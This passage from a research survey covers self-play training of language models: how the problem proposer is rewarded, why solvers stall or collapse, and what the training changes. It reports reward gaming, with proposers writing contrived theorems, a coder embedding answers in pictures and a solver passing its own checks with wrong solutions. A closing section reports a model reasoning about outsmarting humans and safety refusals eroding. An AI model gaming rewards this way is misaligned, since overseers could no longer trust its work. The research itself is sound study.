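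The measure addresses repetition more directly than contrivance. If convoluted "or" statements formed a separate cluster, generating them would count as added variety, just as generating problems in a new branch of mathematics would. Deciding which clusters are worth exploring requires another standard, such as usefulness for a target.

### Human judgement in the rubric

In SGS, that standard comes from the Guide's instructions, which people shaped. Bailey and colleagues ran a long test, read the theorems the proposer wrote, identified their flaws and told the Guide to mark such theorems down. The final instructions name the main flaw, a conclusion with several unrelated "or" clauses, and give it a complexity rating of 3 or 4, which reduces the reward to zero.

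This weakens the paper's central hypothesis, which is that a language model can judge whether a smaller problem is useful for reaching a goal. People noticed the contrived theorems and wrote the rule that the model applied. The low share of "or" conclusions in the full system therefore mainly shows that the proposer responded to a penalty on them. The number of targets proved is a better test because it is not part of the rubric, but the Guide's advantage on that measure was small.

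A simple program could also count "or" clauses. None of the experiments replaced the Guide with such a count, or kept only its relevance rating, so they don't show how much the model's judgement contributed. That judgement also didn't come entirely from the 7-billion-parameter model. The model initially gave its ratings in the right format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini.

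On the other hand, people wrote the rubric once and did not have to inspect each theorem during the run. That takes far less work than writing the problems by hand, and every system of this kind depends on some human choices, including the formula for difficulty. The objection matters more if the rubric has to be rewritten often. A longer run, or one in another subject, might produce a kind of contrived problem that the rubric does not cover, and someone would have to notice it before the rubric could be revised.

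Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a stepping stone useful will change as the solver improves. They propose training the Guide to give high scores to theorems that soon lead to a proof of their target. Its scores would then be based on evidence of which problems helped, instead of a written description of good problems. But that evidence would be hard to interpret, because the solver trains on hundreds of new theorems in each round, and any of them might have contributed to a later proof.

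## How the solver's learning rises, stalls and declines

In most systems that generate their own problems, the solver improves quickly and then levels off, and in some it later gets worse. Huang and colleagues trained R-Zero solvers of several sizes and found that all of them eventually declined, the larger ones later. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after the first iteration and declined from then on. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations, then dropped sharply in the fourth. When Li, He and colleagues ran R-Zero for five iterations, the 4-billion-parameter model ended about where it had started, while their own R-Diverse was still improving.

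### Runs that kept improving

*Absolute Zero*'s larger models showed no such decline. On tests that resemble the training tasks, the coding models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off. Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models gained more on other coding and mathematics tests, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model peaked after only 45 solver training steps, or three iterations of 15 steps each.

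*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop to models that read images. The proposer describes a picture and writes two questions about it, an easy one with an answer and a hard one without. A third role, the coder, writes code that draws the picture. If the solver's answers to the easy question match the proposer's, the drawing probably shows what the proposer described. The solver then trains on the hard question, using the majority vote among its own answers as the answer.

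The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on ten visual benchmarks, for the full system and for two versions that each lack part of the proposer's reward.

| Iteration | Full system | No penalty for repeating picture types | No cap on reward for easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| 2 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
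| 4 | 54.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 54.5 | – | – |

(The paper's text gives 56.6 for the fifth iteration, but the ten scores in its table average 54.5.)

The full system never declined, though its last two iterations added only 0.4 points combined. The evidence for steady improvement comes from this one model. A 4-billion-parameter model made essentially all its gains in the first of three iterations, and a 7-billion-parameter model from another family levelled off after the second.

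Without the penalty for repetition, the proposer settled on a few easily drawn picture types, such as histograms, and the solver ended below its starting score. Without the cap, the coder increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures as text. The solver's score can therefore rise or fall within three iterations of the same loop, depending on how the proposer is rewarded.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels alone cannot explain R-Zero's decline. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline, its share of correct labels was about 22 percentage points higher than the 4-billion-parameter model's share while that model was still improving. Each share comes from 500 questions, so the sampling error is about two points, far too small to explain the difference.

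Label errors could still contribute to the decline, because a larger model may tolerate more of them. But a solver can also decline when every label is correct. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, by Liu, Qi and colleagues, reports that the solver's ability fell and the problems were repetitive in a run on *Absolute Zero*'s tasks, where Python computes the answers.

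### One model in both roles

The next table compares the usual two-model version of R-Zero with the version in which one 4-billion-parameter model does both jobs. It gives average mathematics scores and the share of labels that Gemini judged correct.

| Iteration | Score, two models | Score, one model | Correct labels, two models | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 71.0% | 63.4% |
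| 2 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The single model peaked two iterations earlier than the two separate models and had less accurate labels throughout, but the labels may not explain the whole gap. The single model lost 0.4 points in its second iteration, when 46.6% of its labels were correct, while the two models gained 0.7 points in their third with a similar 48.8%. These are small changes in single runs, so they are only weak evidence that sharing weights does further harm.

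*Absolute Zero* also uses one model as both proposer and solver, but it kept improving for much longer than the single-model version of R-Zero. One likely reason is that its answers come from Python. In single-model R-Zero, every update to the proposer also changes the model that votes on the answers. Using separate models or Python avoids this.

The formula for the proposer's reward probably matters less. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, by Chae, Alam and Rastogi, put R-Zero's formula, which favours a pass rate of one half, into *Absolute Zero*. Validation accuracy ended 2% lower, with no sign of the kind of decline seen in R-Zero.

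### When the answers stop varying

A solver can also stop learning because it becomes too consistent. Two solvers might each pass half of their attempts on 100 problems, but the first passes every problem half the time, while the second always passes 50 problems and always fails the other 50. With eight attempts at each problem, the first solver will have both successes and failures on about 99 problems, and the second will have both on none. The second solver therefore can't learn from comparing its attempts, and a proposer that gets no reward for pass rates of 0 and 1 has nothing to learn from either.

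Bailey and colleagues saw this happen in Self-Guided Self-Play when they compared two ways of training the solver:

- *CISPO* compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does.
- *REINFORCE½*, the method in their main experiments, makes correct proofs more probable, but only for theorems that the solver proves in at most half of its attempts.

With CISPO, the solver's entropy fell rapidly, so its attempts at the same theorem became nearly identical. Pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, so the proposer stopped earning rewards and did not learn. The Guide's scores could not make up for this because the system multiplies them by the difficulty reward, which was zero. The estimated ceiling on the share of theorems proved was essentially the same as for CISPO without generated problems.

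With REINFORCE½, entropy stayed stable, pass rates remained spread out and the proposer learned. Excluding theorems that the solver already proves more than half the time probably helps, because no further updates push their pass rates towards 1. But REINFORCE½, unlike CISPO, also ignores failed attempts, which may explain part of the effect. Bailey and colleagues expect that CISPO could work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

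Low entropy does not explain every decline. Wang and colleagues tracked a 4-billion-parameter solver through 15 rounds of R-Zero and found that its entropy fluctuated but did not predict when accuracy would fall. The variance of the rewards and two measures of variety in the text did not predict it either. A study by He and colleagues found that models with higher initial entropy collapsed sooner when rewarded for agreement. If a lack of entropy were the underlying cause, they should have collapsed later. The researchers regard falling entropy as a consequence of this kind of training.

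### What agreement can teach

He and colleagues give a mathematical account of why rewards for agreement help at first. Suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability $p$. If training fully optimised the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, repeated updates take $p$ from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. As long as the most common answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. He et al. call this *sharpening*.

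Sharpening can raise accuracy substantially without teaching the model anything new. For example, a model's most common answer might be right on 60% of problems. If the model answers correctly 50% of the time on those problems and 20% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 38%. Complete sharpening, after which the model always gives its most common answer, would raise accuracy to 60%, and further sharpening would add nothing. On a set of problems where the most common answer is usually wrong, the same process would lower accuracy.

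He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only increased its confidence in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. Sharpening on one problem can still help with others. They trained the model separately on each of six problems where the most rewarded attempt was usually wrong, and each time it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

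Rewards of this type fail in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of the text led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting degraded more slowly but also collapsed in the end.

How soon a model collapses depends heavily on its starting point. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40 of majority-vote training, and a small Qwen base model by about step 200. A related Qwen model that had already learned from worked reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. used this difference to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with correct answers, by counting the steps until fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training,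 and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

### Why many problems can be worse than few

The theory of sharpening treats each problem separately, so it cannot explain why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer, or why some collapsing models give the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026) proposes an explanation for both in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*.

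In Ding's simplest model, every problem has two possible answers, A and B. The solver's preference for A on problem $i$, measured in log-odds, is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ affects all of them. In a language model, $v$ could be a habit of giving short answers or a favourite number, and $\lambda$ is its influence. At first, half the problems favour A and half favour B, so their pushes on $v$ cancel out. Sampling then tips the balance slightly one way. With three votes per problem, this tilt grows as long as the solver gives its preferred answers with a probability below about 79%, and shrinks above that.

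The outcome is a race. Each $u_i$ receives only its own problem's share of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to settle. The shared $v$ receives a push from every problem, so its growth rate does not depend on how many there are. A larger set gives the tilt more time to grow, until it overturns the problems that favoured the other answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

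$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $p$ is the starting probability of the preferred answer and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value that $F$ can take. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, collapse needs about 660 problems when $p$ is 60% and about 3,400 when it is 70%. Doubling $\lambda$ would divide both numbers by four.

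Simulations matched the formula's main predictions. In a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real network. The mechanism cannot yet be used to forecast collapse, because predictions from the network's initial state were right no more often than always predicting collapse. A bonus for giving varied answers across a batch stopped the shift towards a single answer, but the network then collapsed in another way and its accuracy still fell.

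If the theory carries over to R-Zero, the filter may add to the instability. It keeps only questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and each iteration brings new ones, so the solver always trains on questions for which its answers still vary. That could help explain why R-Zero declined after 45 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run on human-written problems lasted about 1,000. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and settings, and because R-Zero fixes its labels for a whole iteration, whereas Ding's model updates them by a new vote at every step.

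When checking answers is easier than producing them, models can do better by checking their answers than by treating the most common one as correct. In a study by He and colleagues, models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and judged their own solutions. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the solver found wrong solutions that passed the check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The method's success depended on how well the model followed instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-trained version improved with both.

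### Running out of things to learn

Another explanation is that later problems contain too little that the solver has yet to learn. To calculate epiplexity, Liu, Qi and colleagues look for the model $P$, within a fixed limit on size and computation, that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the model itself, and its value for the best model is the epiplexity. The second is the information the model still cannot predict. Good training problems need high epiplexity. A thousand copies of the same addition problem have low values for both terms. A thousand random digits also have low epiplexity, because they contain no pattern to learn, but their second term is high.

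Stronger proposers wrote problems with more epiplexity, and program-writing tasks had more than input-finding or output-prediction tasks. But over repeated rounds of self-play, epiplexity fluctuated widely rather than rising steadily. Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest three remedies, which their experiments do not test: improve the proposer and verifier along with the solver, give the model more parameters or thinking time as training goes on, and have it look for outside information that suits its current ability. They also note that few researchers have validated epiplexity as a measure, and that a pattern can be learnable without being useful for any task.

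In Wang and colleagues' R-Zero run, the learnable information gain reached zero one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it declined. They report a similar order of events for five other methods. Their rule stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. In this run, it would probably have stopped training close to the accuracy peak.

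The five-round plateau between the solver's peak and its decline suggests that the solver can train on familiar material for some time without much harm. A lack of new information therefore explains the plateau better than the decline, which may also have another cause, such as wrong labels or a bias shared across the answers.

### What self-play changes in the model

A higher score on one attempt can mean that a model solves new problems or that it more reliably solves ones it could already solve sometimes. Measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, for small and large $k$ helps to tell these apart. Suppose an untrained model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, and training raises this to 50% on four-fifths of them and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model would be expected to solve more problems than the untrained one with one attempt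 (40% against 10%) but fewer with 64 attempts (80% against 99.9%).

Chae and colleagues compared *Absolute Zero*'s 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models with the base models they were trained from. On two programming benchmarks and the AIME competition, the trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The drop with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the results show that training made answers more reliable but do not establish that the models lost any abilities.

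Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot take a model beyond what it could already do, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model produces. Taken strictly, this is a weak limit, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. In practice, it rules out solutions that are too improbable to turn up in training. Training on easier problems can make some of these solutions probable enough to appear. For example, a solver that learns a lemma from one problem may then produce a proof that uses it when attempting another. This could be how Bailey and colleagues' system proved some theorems that a model trained in the ordinary way on the same targets did not.

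About 45.7% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights were exactly the same after training, which is fewer than in comparable models after reinforcement learning on fixed problems and more than after supervised fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues also took 800 output-prediction problems from different stages of the run. The later problems were harder, and the trained model wrote longer answers to them and shorter answers to the easy ones. The original model adjusted the length of its answers much less.

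### Side effects on behaviour

Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with *Absolute Zero*, and its written reasoning in one response described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended research on safer training. The example does not show that self-play caused the remark, since the original model might also occasionally produce such text.

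Later tests give firmer evidence that this kind of training can weaken safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) trained instruction-trained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models for 500 steps with *Absolute Zero* or EVOL-RL, another self-training method, and tracked how often they refused requests in a safety test. Refusal rates started at 96% to 99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, and settled at around 70% to 75%. *Absolute Zero*'s larger models were still getting better at their tasks at 200 steps, so a trainer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the drop in refusals.

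*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined the problems and solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model produced under *Absolute Zero*, and concluded that bad data was unlikely to have caused the model's decline in safety. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model to imitate the correct solutions from the same run. This copy scored 52.25% on their measure of safe responses, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by self-play.

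Imitation did more damage than reinforcement learning, so the self-play reward cannot be the whole explanation. Long training on a narrow set of coding tasks may weaken earlier safety training whatever the method, in which case human-written coding problems could have a similar effect. Testing this would require training one copy of the same model on human-written problems and another on self-generated problems for equally long, and measuring refusals throughout.
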